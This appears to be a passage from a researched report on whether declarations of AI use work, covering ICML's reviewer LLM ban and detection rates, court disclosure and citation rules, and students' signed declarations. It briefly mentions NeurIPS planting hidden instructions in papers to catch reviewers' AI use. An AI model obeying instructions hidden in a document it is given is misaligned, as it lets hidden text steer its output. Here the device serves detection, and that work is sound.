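The organisers flagged and deleted 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. Fifty-one reviewers had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews, and the organisers deleted all of their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool. Of the 506 people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers with papers still under consideration. The organisers rejected all 497 papers that these people were reviewing on behalf of, about 2% of all submissions. This also penalised co-authors, who may not have known how their colleague was writing reviews.

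Agarwal and colleagues say that a flag shows only that the reviewer used an LLM at some point, and they do not judge the reviewer's intentions or the quality of the review. Some of the reviewers they caught wrote to them to admit the breach and accept responsibility.

The same check flagged about 2.9% of some 34,000 reviews under Policy B, nearly twice the rate under the ban. The organisers took no action on the flagged Policy B reviews. A flag did not prove a breach, because Policy B let reviewers upload the paper and have an LLM polish their text. Most of these reviewers had also asked for Policy B, so the difference in rates reflects differences between the two groups of reviewers as well as between the rules.

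### Did the undertaking change what reviewers did?

The comparison is fairer among reviewers whom the organisers assigned to a policy at random. Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, which classes a text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It classed 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under Policy B. Because assignment was random, the promise not to use AI very probably caused the difference. But it did not change most reviewers' behaviour. The share of reviews with some sign of AI was 51.8% under the ban, about a fifth lower than the 64.6% under Policy B.

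The share of reviews that Pangram classed as human-written also varied with reviewers' preferences. In a wider sample, it was 59.0% among reviewers who had asked for the ban, 47.4% among those who were happy with either policy and got the ban, and 29.0% among those who had asked for Policy B. For papers whose authors had insisted on a ban, Pangram classed only 50.6% of reviews as human-written.

Detector errors are unlikely to explain all of this. Evanko and Di Natale report that Pangram flagged four of 12,908 reviewer comments sent to the American Association for Cancer Research's journals before ChatGPT's release. Researchers may write differently now, though, and some may have used a grammar tool that the ban exempted. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* measured detectors' errors on LLM-polished reviews. Those errors are a serious problem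 under Policy B, which allows polishing, but less of a problem under a total ban, which forbids it. Pangram also misses some breaches, since it can't detect that a reviewer used an LLM only to understand the paper.

Kim and colleagues' July 2026 survey received 1,486 valid responses, including 732 from reviewers who said they had been under the ban. Of these 732, 165 (22.5%) reported using an LLM. Under Policy B, 91.5% reported using one, and 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy explicitly disallowed, such as having the LLM brainstorm feedback or identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses. People who broke the rules often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. Among reviewers who had not used an LLM and explained why, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy, which also suggests that the agreement had an effect.

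Comparing the survey with Pangram's results suggests that reviewers under the ban underreported their LLM use. Under Policy B, 91.5% of surveyed reviewers reported using an LLM, while Pangram found signs of AI in 64.6% of reviews. This makes sense because many used LLMs for reading, which leaves no trace in the text. The survey figure should also be higher than Pangram's under the ban, but only 22.5% of surveyed reviewers reported using an LLM, while Pangram found signs of AI in 51.8% of reviews. Either the people who answered the survey were unusually compliant or some of them did not tell the truth, even anonymously, and both explanations are plausible.

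ICML's instructions said that generative AI was "not permitted in any form" in the work of area chairs, who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend a decision. But Kim and colleagues say that area chairs received no specific guidance, and some of those who avoided LLMs said in a survey that they hadn't been sure whether LLMs were allowed. Of the 160 area chairs who responded, 75 (46.9%) had used an LLM, about twice the share among reviewers under the ban. Area chairs do different work from reviewers, so this is weak evidence that people follow a rule less often when it only appears in the instructions than when they accept it individually and see it again with each assignment.

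### What share of the breaches did the check catch?

The check flagged 1.5% of reviews, while 22.5% of reviewers admitted a breach. The simplest estimate divides the first figure by the second, which suggests the check caught about 7% of breaches, or one in 15. Pangram classed 52.2% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, leaving about 48% with signs of AI. Dividing by 48 instead gives about 3%, or one in 32.

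The first of these calculations divides a share of reviews by a share of reviewers. Reviewers under the ban wrote nearly five reviews each on average, and someone who used an LLM for only one of them still counts as having broken the ban. It is fairer to count reviewers in both shares. The survey also excluded the reviewers who had been caught, so they have to be added back. If 22.5% of the other 10,800 or so reviewers under the ban used an LLM, that is about 2,420 people. Adding the 506 who were caught gives about 2,930, of whom the check caught about 17%.

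If 48% of the reviews involved AI, as Pangram's results suggest, and reviewers wrote similar numbers of reviews, then at least 48% of reviewers, or about 5,400 people, used AI at least once. The check caught at most 9% of them.

| What the sum compares | Calculation | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged reviews with reviewers who admitted a breach | 1.5% ÷ 22.5% | 7% |
| Flagged reviews with reviews showing signs of AI | 1.5% ÷ 48% | 3% |
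| Reviewers caught with reviewers who broke the ban, from the survey | 506 ÷ 2,930 | 17% |
| Reviewers caught with reviewers who broke the ban, from Pangram | 506 ÷ 5,400 or more | 9% or less |

The 17% is probably too high, because the survey respondents were volunteers. ICML gave its Gold award to the top 25% of reviewers, but 41% of respondents had one, and more conscientious reviewers may also be more likely to keep their word. When Kim and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for the awards, the share admitting a breach barely changed, to 23.3%. But reweighting can't correct for people who ignored the survey to hide a breach. Detector errors could make the estimates based on Pangram too high or too low. All four estimates still imply that the check caught only a small minority of the people who broke the ban.

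Most of the breaches the check missed were probably less serious than the ones it caught. Across both policies, reviewers who used LLMs mostly mentioned polishing their own text (73.8%) and understanding the paper (66.5%), both of which breach the ban. If the check worked about 80% of the time, as it did in the trials, then about 2% of the reviews under the ban (1.5 ÷ 0.8) contained text copied from an LLM that had been given the paper. So the check may have caught most of the behaviour that worries authors most, but very little of the rest. The difficulty is that every reviewer had affirmed the same sentence, and they broke it whether they had ChatGPT write the review or asked it what a term meant.

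### Scores and decisions hardly changed

Papers did about equally well under either policy. Among papers whose authors allowed Policy B, 27.0% of those that the organisers moved to the ban were accepted, compared with 26.5% of the rest. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6, and reviewers were about equally confident. Reviews under Policy B were about 7% longer, which may partly explain why area chairs rated them very slightly higher.

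Kim and colleagues also compared reviews of the same paper, using 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each randomised group. The average scores differed by 0.002 points. Reviews under Policy B were 199 characters longer, and area chairs rated the two groups about the same.

The two groups agreed to different rules on LLM use, but the share of reviews with signs of AI differed by only 12.8 percentage points, so their similar average scores don't show that using an LLM leaves a reviewer's score unchanged. If the policy influenced scores only through the AI use that Pangram can detect, the difference in average scores would be about an eighth of the effect on the affected reviews. Dividing the 95% confidence interval for that difference (−0.067 to 0.071) by 0.128 gives a range for the effect of about half a point in either direction, which could matter for a borderline paper.

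Authors may also have had other reasons for requiring the ban. The organisers said one of their aims was to respect authors who did not want their papers fed to LLMs, and similar scores do not help an author whose unpublished paper was entered into a chatbot. Some reviewers also felt strongly about this, saying in the survey that using an LLM would be disrespectful to authors or would share their work with a third party.

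### Bans at other journals and conferences

The American Association for Cancer Research banned reviewers at its journals from using generative AI in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale report that the number of reviewer comments that Pangram flagged fell by more than 50% in the last quarter of 2023, but the counts they give, 46 before and 34 after, are a drop of 26%. With numbers this small, the drop could easily be chance, and there was no comparison group. Detections then resumed their upward trend, and in 2024 Pangram flagged 348 of 7,211 reviewer comments (4.8%). That is far below the share at ICML, but the cancer journals' figures are two years older and come from a field that had adopted AI less widely.

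At ICML, reviewers' agreement not to use AI reduced signs of AI by about a fifth. At the cancer journals, any reduction was of a similar size and did not last. ICML's experiment covered only one round of reviewing, so nobody knows whether its effect would last longer.

Kim and colleagues list several computer vision conferences that also ban LLMs in reviewing, and a larger group of venues that allow them only for improving the language. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, banned reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots in 2026 and used its own hidden instructions, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, objected to "treating your reviewers as suspects". He had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden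 text, so the check can also hurt authors who did nothing wrong. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, told The Transmitter that researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" for it.

Reviewers in ICML's survey doubted that anyone could enforce a rule on LLM use. Some concluded that only a total ban makes sense, since people will stretch any permission. Others thought that such rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors", and many wanted conferences to judge the quality of a review instead of how it was written. Of the reviewers who had used an LLM, 82.6% said they would stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews.

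ICLR allows reviewers to use LLMs but requires them to disclose it. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, anyone who uses an LLM to write or edit a review must say so and submit their own original assessment, along with their exchanges with the LLM. A substantial mismatch between the original and the final review counts as misrepresentation, and the organisers may reject all of the reviewer's papers. The organisers can make this comparison only if the reviewer discloses using an LLM, because other reviewers don't submit an original.

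## What must lawyers and witnesses declare to a court, and do they?

Most courts ask lawyers for nothing about their use of AI beyond the signature they already put on every document. Judges who want more ask for anything from a promise that nobody used AI to a list of the paragraphs it wrote. Few people seem to make these declarations. The Federal Court of Canada has required them since late 2023, but only three or four of the almost 28,000 filings it received in 2024 included one.

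Canada also has the best census of the rules. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, found that 167 of the 249 had no AI policy in July 2026 and 82 had rules or guidance. Nineteen, fewer than one in ten, required people to disclose AI use, and six banned some uses of it. In the United States, what people must disclose often depends on the judge. Michelle Yeary, who surveyed judges' orders for the Drug and Device Law Blog in April 2026, calls the result a patchwork.

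### Promising that nobody used AI

In New South Wales, a practice note from the Chief Justice requires anyone who gives an affidavit or witness statement to say in it that AI "was not used in generating its content". This summary comes from *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, a 2026 consultation paper by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales. A lawyer who uses AI for a written argument must instead verify in the document itself that every authority it cites exists, is accurate and is relevant.

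Some American judges extend the ban to lawyers' own documents. Yeary describes an order by a judge in southern Ohio that prohibits using AI to prepare any filing, with exceptions for search engines and Microsoft's office software. Violations can lead to dismissal of the lawsuit. In the Western District of North Carolina, filers must certify that they used no AI for research, except for AI built into traditional legal research tools. A lawyer there can sign the certificate after asking an AI assistant inside a legal database for relevant cases, but not after asking ChatGPT.

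### Saying where AI was used

The Federal Court of Canada's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) requires a party to declare in the first paragraph of a document any content that AI generated. In the court's model sentence, AI was "used to generate content in this document at paragraphs 20-30". The duty applies when the role of AI "resembles that of a co-author", but not when AI only suggested changes that a person then considered and made by hand. On a literal reading, a lawyer who pastes in a sentence from ChatGPT must declare it, but a lawyer who retypes a suggested correction need not. The court promises not to hold a declaration against anyone, and whoever signs the document is responsible for its accuracy whether or not it includes a declaration.

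Under the local rules of the Northern District of Texas, a brief prepared with generative AI "must disclose this fact on the first page", and the judge may then ask which parts. Judge José Arteaga, in Pennsylvania, requires filers to identify the AI-generated passages at the start, name the tool, explain how they used it and certify that they verified every citation. Judge Kang, in northern California, also requires filers to keep records of the text that AI drafted, in case the court asks to see them. That requirement is unusual, because few of these orders give a judge anything to compare the disclosure with.

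Two federal judges in Florida added their own versions in 2026. The Middle District of Florida's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an order of 2 April, requires everyone who appears before one Jacksonville judge to end each filing with a certificate. The certificate must state either that they used no generative AI to draft the filing, or that a person checked whatever AI drafted and confirmed that the citations are real and accurate. The person who checks need not be the one who signs.

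The Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which an Orlando judge issued for a single case on 27 May, is much harsher. Filers must copy one of two certificates word for word and sign it under penalty of perjury. They either certify that AI "was not utilized in the preparation of this filing in any way" or describe the use of AI and swear that they have personally read every case. A false certificate can lead to criminal prosecution, and a lawyer who cites a nonexistent case could lose the right to practise in the district.

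The Orlando judge justified the order by arguing that AI makes bad filings easy to produce, while taxpayers pay for the hours a court spends discovering that a cited case doesn't exist. The order exempts traditional searches on Westlaw, LexisNexis or Google, but anyone unsure whether a tool counts as AI must treat it as AI. This rule protects honest filers from accidental perjury, but it probably also means that the judge will read many certificates about trivial help, such as a word processor suggesting the end of a sentence.

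### Vouching for the citations

Ontario's rules require a lawyer to certify the authenticity of the authorities cited in every factum (a written argument), whether or not AI helped write it.

Florida's Supreme Court took a similar approach for the state's own courts from 15 June 2026. The National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026) explains that everyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, now represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A judge who finds this untrue can impose anything from a reprimand to dismissal. According to the court's commentary, the change is mainly meant to replace the varied orders in which local courts had required filers to disclose AI use. This change and a federal judge's requirement in Orlando for a sworn account of AI use began within three weeks of each other.

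This is a narrow responsibility claim. A judge can test it by looking up the cited case, which takes minutes and requires no knowledge of how the lawyer works. It does not cover facts that a chatbot invented, or a real case that the lawyer cites accurately without having thought about it.

In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked the output. In June 2024 the court announced that it would not adopt a special rule, so lawyers there still sign under the ordinary rules. It also warned that using AI would not excuse a filing that otherwise deserved a sanction. In Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough*, one lawyer defends relying on the ordinary rules by pointing out that no court has ever required the signer to reveal which sentences a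 partner wrote and which a summer clerk wrote. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk of northern Texas, whom Yeary quotes, distinguishes AI from lawyers because lawyers swear an oath to put aside their biases and represent their clients faithfully, and the people who design AI systems do not.

### How many people declare

National Magazine's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’* reports that Chief Justice Paul Crampton of the Federal Court of Canada said in an interview that there had been "only three or four" declarations of AI use. Even four would be only one for every 7,000 filings. Authors who submitted to JAMA Network journals declared AI use at nearly 200 times that rate.

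The 28,000 filings may well be new cases rather than individual documents, since more than 24,000 of them concerned immigration. If so, the share of documents with a declaration is even lower. Some filings contain little original writing, and some lawyers will have used AI only in ways that the notice exempts. But if AI had generated text in 1% of the filings, the court should have received about 280 declarations.

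Crampton offered three explanations: people were not using AI to draft, did not know about the rule, or were deliberately ignoring it. By October 2025 the first had become hard to believe. Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*, reports his remark that when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI, more than half the room raise their hands. Like the surveys of scientists, a show of hands covers all of a person's work, not one filing. Crampton gave no newer count of declarations, but said that very few lawyers were declaring AI use and called this "disconcerting".

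The court had already promised to draw no adverse inference from a declaration, which is the first thing Macintosh Zheng recommends to courts without a policy. Few declarations have followed. Making one can still put a party at a disadvantage, since Crampton's stated purpose was to let opponents look more closely at the citations.

### Counting invented citations

Judges discover some undeclared AI use, usually because a chatbot has invented a case. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about such inventions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it listed 712 cases at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them decided that year. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. That is an increase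 of about five cases a day. One of the oldest cases in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case of June 2023 in which a lawyer relied on precedents that ChatGPT had made up.

The database counts people who used AI carelessly and got caught. It omits lawyers who have ChatGPT write an entire brief, check every citation and tell nobody, as well as those whose invented cases escaped both the judge and the other side. Charlotin warns, in a note that beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* reproduces, that the database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings.

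The number is also a poor guide to how many people broke a disclosure rule. Most courts have no such rule, so a lawyer there could use AI without having to mention it. The database includes people who represent themselves, many of whom may never have heard of a standing order. An analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society left them out to focus on American lawyers, and its author warned that the sample was out of date almost immediately. Some of the growth must also come from judges and opponents who now know to look. Canadian courts and tribunals had flagged invented citations in 186 decisions by early July 2026, up from 111 in March, according to Macintosh Zheng.

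### Cases in which a declaration mattered

The Federal Court of Canada first penalised a lawyer personally for undeclared AI use in June 2025, in the immigration case *Hussein v Canada*. An associate judge found that AI had invented two of the citations in the lawyer's written argument. The lawyer had not made the required declaration and had to pay $100. Crampton called the order "a signal" and told Schmitz that larger awards or contempt proceedings could follow. The fake citations revealed the AI use, so a lawyer who also failed to declare it but checked the citations would probably have avoided the penalty.

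In *Kohls v Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, the state's expert on AI and misinformation submitted a sworn declaration citing two academic articles that did not exist. Mosby reports in *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report* that the court refused to consider the expert's testimony. The Civil Justice Council describes the error as accidental. The oath did not prevent it because penalties for false statements threaten people who know they are lying, and this expert apparently believed the references were real. A notice that AI had helped to draft the declaration would at least have given the other side a reason to check the references.

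In England, two witnesses damaged their evidence by describing their AI tool vaguely. *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*, a client alert from the law firm Reed Smith, describes *Godwin v Godwin*, which the High Court decided in April 2026. The defendant and his former wife had prepared their statements with what they called "a digital assistant", which turned out to be ChatGPT. They said they had written the drafts themselves and used it only for grammar, spelling and presentation. But the drafts were missing, so nobody could check what ChatGPT had changed. The judge also doubted that technically sophisticated people would need it for spelling, and concluded that the court had to treat the evidence with caution.

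The witnesses may have been telling the truth. If so, a lack of supporting evidence and a phrase that sounded evasive hurt them.

American judges have been readier to act on false citations than on false accounts of AI use. Judge Nina Wang of the federal court in Colorado has dealt with both. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible $5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026) reports her March 2026 order in a libel suit over the 2020 election. She had earlier sanctioned lawyers in the case $6,000 over citations that AI had invented. In the new order, she wrote that her previous admonitions and sanctions appeared to have had "little, if any, remedial impact", and raised the possibility of another $5,000 penalty for the lawyers' citations, which anyone can look up.

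### A certificate and free speech

*Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) also requires an AI certificate with every filing from 1 December 2025. Everyone who contributed to the drafting must sign it, and anyone who used generative AI must certify that a person checked the language it generated and that the cited authorities exist. The court may strike out a filing without a certificate, though the filer may submit it again. The order goes further than Rule 11, which covers only the person who presents the document, because every drafter must sign. Read literally, it would even cover a lawyer who ghostwrites papers for someone without a lawyer.

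The plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* asked Wang to withdraw the order, arguing that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, breached his rights to due process and equal protection, and intruded on his confidential preparation for the case. In April 2026 Wang rejected all of these arguments in a single sentence as "without merit".

The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog written mostly by professors, gives the fuller reasoning in *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026). Courts already compel many statements, such as word counts, tables of contents and disclosures of who paid for a brief, and they forbid others, such as personal insults to a judge. These rules do not generally face First Amendment scrutiny. A rule that forced lawyers to express a viewpoint, such as by reciting the Pledge of Allegiance in their briefs, might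 be different, but an AI certificate only states a fact about the document. This argument is convincing, but the ruling itself carries little weight elsewhere because it is one trial judge's brief decision on her own order and does not bind other courts.

### Why England would treat evidence differently from argument

The Civil Justice Council has reasoned most carefully about which documents need a declaration. Its working group, led by the judge Sir Colin Birss, published an interim report in February 2026, invited comments until April, and published its final report at the end of October.

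For legal argument, the group thinks a named lawyer is enough, without a declaration about AI. Barristers and solicitors must already avoid misleading the court and making points that are not properly arguable. A court that receives false material can admonish the lawyer publicly, make them pay costs, refer them to their regulator or start contempt proceedings. A declaration would add little, and it would force the court to decide which uses of AI must be declared. The group expected that question to become harder as AI spreads through ordinary legal software, and worried that the answers would lead to more questions and delay. In its interim report, the group also asked whether declarations should name the tool. It thought this might make AI use more transparent, but could also seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the product. In its final report, the group rejected a general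 duty for lawyers to identify their tools.

Evidence is different because a lawyer cannot answer for what a witness remembers. English rules require a witness statement to be in the witness's own words where practicable. In the Business and Property Courts, which hear the larger commercial cases, a lawyer may draft the statement but may not go beyond the record of what the witness told them. A lawyer who uses AI to put the witness's point better would already seem to break that rule. The interim report therefore proposed a declaration that nobody had used AI to generate the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". Transcription and spelling checks would be exempt.

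According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*, the group said in a 30 June update that existing professional duties were "sufficient" for pleadings and written arguments, and it planned no new requirements for them. Respondents disagreed about witness statements. Many worried that AI could reshape evidence without anyone noticing, but the group also asked whether statements of truth and cross-examination already dealt with this.

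By October it had decided that they did not. The final report makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The main changes since February are in who makes the declaration and what it covers.

| Document | Interim proposal, February 2026 | Final recommendation, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleadings and written arguments | A named lawyer takes responsibility; no declaration | The same |
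| Witness statements about the facts | For trial statements, the lawyer declares that AI did not generate or rephrase the evidence | The witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the substance |
| Expert reports | The expert explains any AI use beyond routine tasks and names the tools | The expert declares any AI influence on the substance, in enough detail for others to test it |

Under the new wording, quoted in Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), a witness signing a statement would declare that no AI tool has "generated or influenced its substantive content". The group stressed that it cared about the result, not whether AI was used or which tool was chosen. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, notes that the declaration would not bar any particular tool. A witness could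 therefore use ChatGPT to correct spelling and still sign.

Witnesses who make the declaration in place of their lawyer know whether they asked a chatbot for help, but they may not know what software their solicitor used to turn an interview into a draft. The two people in *Godwin v Godwin* could also have signed this declaration in good faith, and the judge would have been no better able to tell whether it was true.

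"Influenced" is harder to apply than "generated". In Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*, lawyers said the word might cover even routine preparation and research. *R v FGD*, a criminal case described by Reed Smith, suggests why the group might want a broad word. In June 2026 the Court of Appeal considered a complainant whose phone contained mock cross-examination questions and suggested answers written by AI. The court held that this was witness coaching, which English law forbids. A witness who rehearsed like that and then dictated a statement unaided could truthfully claim to have produced every word, even though AI might have influenced all of it.

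Experts may include AI-generated material in their evidence, as long as they identify and explain it. The interim report cites a 2025 survey by the training company Bond Solon in which 20% of 525 expert witnesses had used AI in that role. The report also argues that an expert who hides AI use could gain an unfair advantage over the expert on the other side. Jacqueline So (2026) reported on 9 November, in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*, that one English judge had already told experts to be open about their use of AI. The rest of the scheme needs a new practice direction from the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, so for now witnesses sign the same statement of truth as before.

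The reasoning about named lawyers does not apply to people who represent themselves, because they have no regulator or professional duties. They were outside the working group's remit, but the group asked the council to consider guidance for them "as a matter of urgency". The interim report had suggested that a declaration might at least alert the court to possible errors, though people might ignore the requirement, and it left the question open. The Federal Court of Canada recognised the same difference between lawyers and everyone else, but thought it unfair to burden only people without lawyers, so it requires everyone to declare.

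## What is a student's signed declaration worth?

A signed declaration does little by itself to stop students from using AI, or to reveal that they have. It matters more once a university has other evidence, because the signature can then make the penalty heavier. The clearest example is a pair of February 2026 judgments in which a German court let the University of Kassel end the degrees of two students who had signed declarations and used AI without disclosing it.

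### Why responsibility is not enough in an exam

Editors and judges can accept a text if someone takes responsibility for it, but an examiner reads an essay on the causes of the First World War only as evidence of what the student can do. If ChatGPT wrote the essay, it is weak evidence of that. A student who checks every line and accepts full responsibility has shown some skill at checking, but a mark in history is supposed to certify more than that.

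The education lawyer Sibylle Schwarz (2026), in *KI in Prüfungen*, quotes a 2025 decision from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, under which candidates deceive when they pass off work as independent despite having had unauthorised help. In a case about a pupil's homework, Hamburg's administrative court likened using AI to write a text to having a third person do the work (Verwaltungsgericht Hamburg, 2025). Neither ruling depends on whether the text is accurate. Exams also compare candidates with one another, so one candidate's extra help is unfair to the rest. Schwarz traces that principle to a 1972 case about which law books candidates could use in a state examination.

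The argument depends on what the examiner wants to test. In *Prüfungen und Abschlussarbeiten in Zeiten von KI*, legal advice for examiners at the University of Potsdam, Radcke suggests that examiners can allow AI and build the question around it, so that students document how they used it to reach an answer. Using a chatbot well is then part of the skill being marked, and the examiner learns more from an accurate account of that use than from a promise that the student worked independently.

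### What students and teachers sign

The Joint Council for Qualifications, which sets common rules for the exam boards behind GCSEs and A levels in Britain, requires candidates to sign a declaration that their coursework is their own. The teacher must then sign to confirm this and that the candidate did the work under the required conditions. A teacher who has doubts should not sign. If a school discovers cheating before the candidate signs, it can handle it internally, but afterwards it must report it to the exam board.

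The teacher's signature is worth something because the teacher has seen the pupil's other work. In the Hamburg case, for example, an eighth-year pupil had kept a reading diary at home about a book the class was reading in English. The teacher noticed that the summary and a character description used grammar and phrasing well above the pupil's usual level. The pupil's class test on the same subject was full of grammar and spelling mistakes. The school gave the diary the lowest possible mark, and the court refused to grant the pupil interim relief. It held that ChatGPT would have been a permitted aid only if the school had expressly allowed it.

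A lecturer marking essays from 200 students has usually never seen most of them write, so universities rely largely on the student's word. In a typical German declaration, quoted by Radcke, the student states that they wrote the work "independently" and used only permitted and stated sources and aids. This sentence makes both an origin claim and a disclosure claim, and some universities ask students to affirm it in lieu of an oath. Universität Erfurt's *Eigenständigkeitserklärung (eingesetzte Hilfsmittel)* adds a responsibility claim, making the student answerable for the quality of the text and the choice of content. It also refers to a separate form that lists which aids are allowed.

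Universität Gießen publishes a narrower statement for students to attach to their written work, saying they used no generative AI for its literal wording. A student who took the whole argument from ChatGPT and wrote it up unaided could sign that truthfully. It is less clear whether the same student could claim to have worked "independently". Radcke asks where independence ends if only the idea came from AI, and leaves the question open.

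### What students say and what they do

The best-known evidence on whether students fill in these forms is from King's College London, where business students had to declare any AI use with their coursework. In a 2024 study, Chahna Gonsalves, a senior lecturer there, reported that up to 74% had not complied. Accounts differ on whom that figure covers. QS Insights Magazine describes it as the share of AI users who did not declare their use. If it instead counts every student who left the form blank, it includes some who had used no AI. Either way, students could evidently skip the form easily, even though the university called it compulsory.

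Gonsalves told the magazine that the university had not known in 2023 how students were using AI, and that the form was "an exploratory step" towards openness. King's College London has since made the possible consequences clearer. Its *King's guidance on generative AI for teaching, assessment and feedback* warns that misrepresenting AI use may also fall under the university's rules on non-academic misconduct. According to *King's Spent £35k on Copilot AI as 10 Students Expelled*, a report in the student newspaper Roar News based on freedom of information requests, the university has expelled ten students for misusing AI since 2022. That is a tiny number, but it does not show how many students received lighter penalties.

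Students' own accounts are more reassuring. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 students at seven universities in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland, led from Edinburgh Napier University. Of those who used AI in their studies, 67% said they would not use it for any part of an assessment if told not to. Among habitual users, 5.2% admitted using it "most of the time" or "always" even when they knew it was forbidden. The researchers concluded that among users "the majority of students are honest the majority of the time".

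Suppose the survey's proportions hold in a course of 200 students. About 136 would use AI in their studies, since 32% of respondents said they did not. About 45 of them would not say they would obey a ban, and if all the users counted as habitual, about seven would routinely ignore one. A lecturer could expect some false declarations from such a group every year, even if everyone answered the survey honestly.

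They may not have. The 67% reflects what students expect to do in an imagined situation, while the King's figure reflects what students did with a real form. Neither study checked students' answers against the texts they handed in. That is a reason for caution, because ICML reviewers working under a ban admitted far less AI use, even anonymously, than a detector's results suggested.

Surveys differ even on how many students use AI at all. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), a report from the Higher Education Policy Institute, found that 95% of 1,054 British undergraduates used AI and that 94% used it to support assessed work. In the Edinburgh Napier survey, by contrast, 32% did not use AI. The surveys reached different students and asked different questions, and people who object to AI may have been more likely to answer one than the other. Much of the use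 in both will have been permitted, so neither figure measures cheating.

There are ways to ask about cheating that protect the person answering. Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools*, used a modified version of one of them, the list experiment. In the standard design, researchers show one group of respondents a list of harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. A second group sees the same list plus the sensitive statement. Nobody reveals which statements apply, but the averages reveal how common the sensitive behaviour is:

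share admitting the behaviour = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.5, about 40% of the second group did the sensitive thing. Newton found that most surveyed students were using generative AI, and that almost all were often assessed by methods vulnerable to cheating. The same technique could estimate how many students have signed a false declaration, which would be more informative than asking them directly.

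Wonkhe (2026), a British higher education policy site, sorts students into those determined to use AI whatever the rules, those who give in under pressure, and those who avoid it or limit it to what they think is ethical. By this account, a declaration form can influence only the second group, because the first will sign it anyway and the third would behave the same without it.

### The Kassel judgments

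The two Kassel students had signed a statement that they had done the work without unauthorised help, according to Acurio, a company that offers citation checks. One had submitted a bachelor's thesis in computer science (case 7 K 2134/24.KS) and the other a term paper for a master's degree in public management (7 K 2515/25.KS). The university treated both cases as serious deception, failed the work and barred both students from resitting, which ended their degrees. On 25 February 2026 the Administrative Court of Kassel dismissed their claims against the university. *Regeln für Hochschulprüfungen* (Brandstädter, 2026), an article in the newspaper taz, reads as if the court itself had failed the students, but it only upheld the university's decision.

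The court drew no distinction between help from a person and help from an AI system. It reasoned that work stops being independent "already with a single undeclared use of generative AI" (Acurio's translation). This test is very strict, and a student who had ChatGPT rephrase one paragraph could fail it. Not all universities apply it literally. *Handreichung Täuschungen*, Hochschule Düsseldorf's May 2026 guidance for examiners, says that using AI only to check spelling and grammar is usually allowed, unless the examiner is marking spelling and grammar.

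The university had to prove the computer science student's AI use without a confession or a recording of the screen. Radcke quotes the kinds of evidence that the court accepted in that case, which were a striking gap between oral and written performance, oddities typical of AI text, and the candidate's behaviour afterwards. German law lets a court combine such signs in what lawyers call prima facie proof. Schwarz sets out the two conditions, from a 2025 decision of the Federal Administrative Court:

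- The known facts must form a typical pattern from which general experience justifies the conclusion that the candidate cheated.
- Nothing in the particular case may make some other explanation a serious possibility.

If the university meets both, the candidate has to show that something else could really have happened. Courts developed this method for older kinds of cheating. In a 1984 case, a candidate's answer matched the examiners' confidential model solution, partly word for word, and the simplest explanation was that the candidate had seen it. With AI the pattern is weaker because many honest students write smooth prose and then freeze in an oral exam, as the Düsseldorf guidance warns examiners. A poor oral performance is a reason for suspicion only if the student cannot answer basic questions about their own thesis. Because experts may disagree on which questions are basic, the university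 should also have other evidence.

If prima facie proof fails, the judge weighs all the evidence as usual. The university bears the burden of proof, so the student wins if the evidence leaves the question open. Courts fully review findings of deception, whereas they give examiners considerable freedom over marks.

The judgment against the master's student is final. In the computer science case, the court gave permission to appeal, and by June the Hessian Higher Administrative Court had taken it up, according to Schwarz. The computer science judgment, which covers how to prove AI use most fully, could therefore still be overturned.

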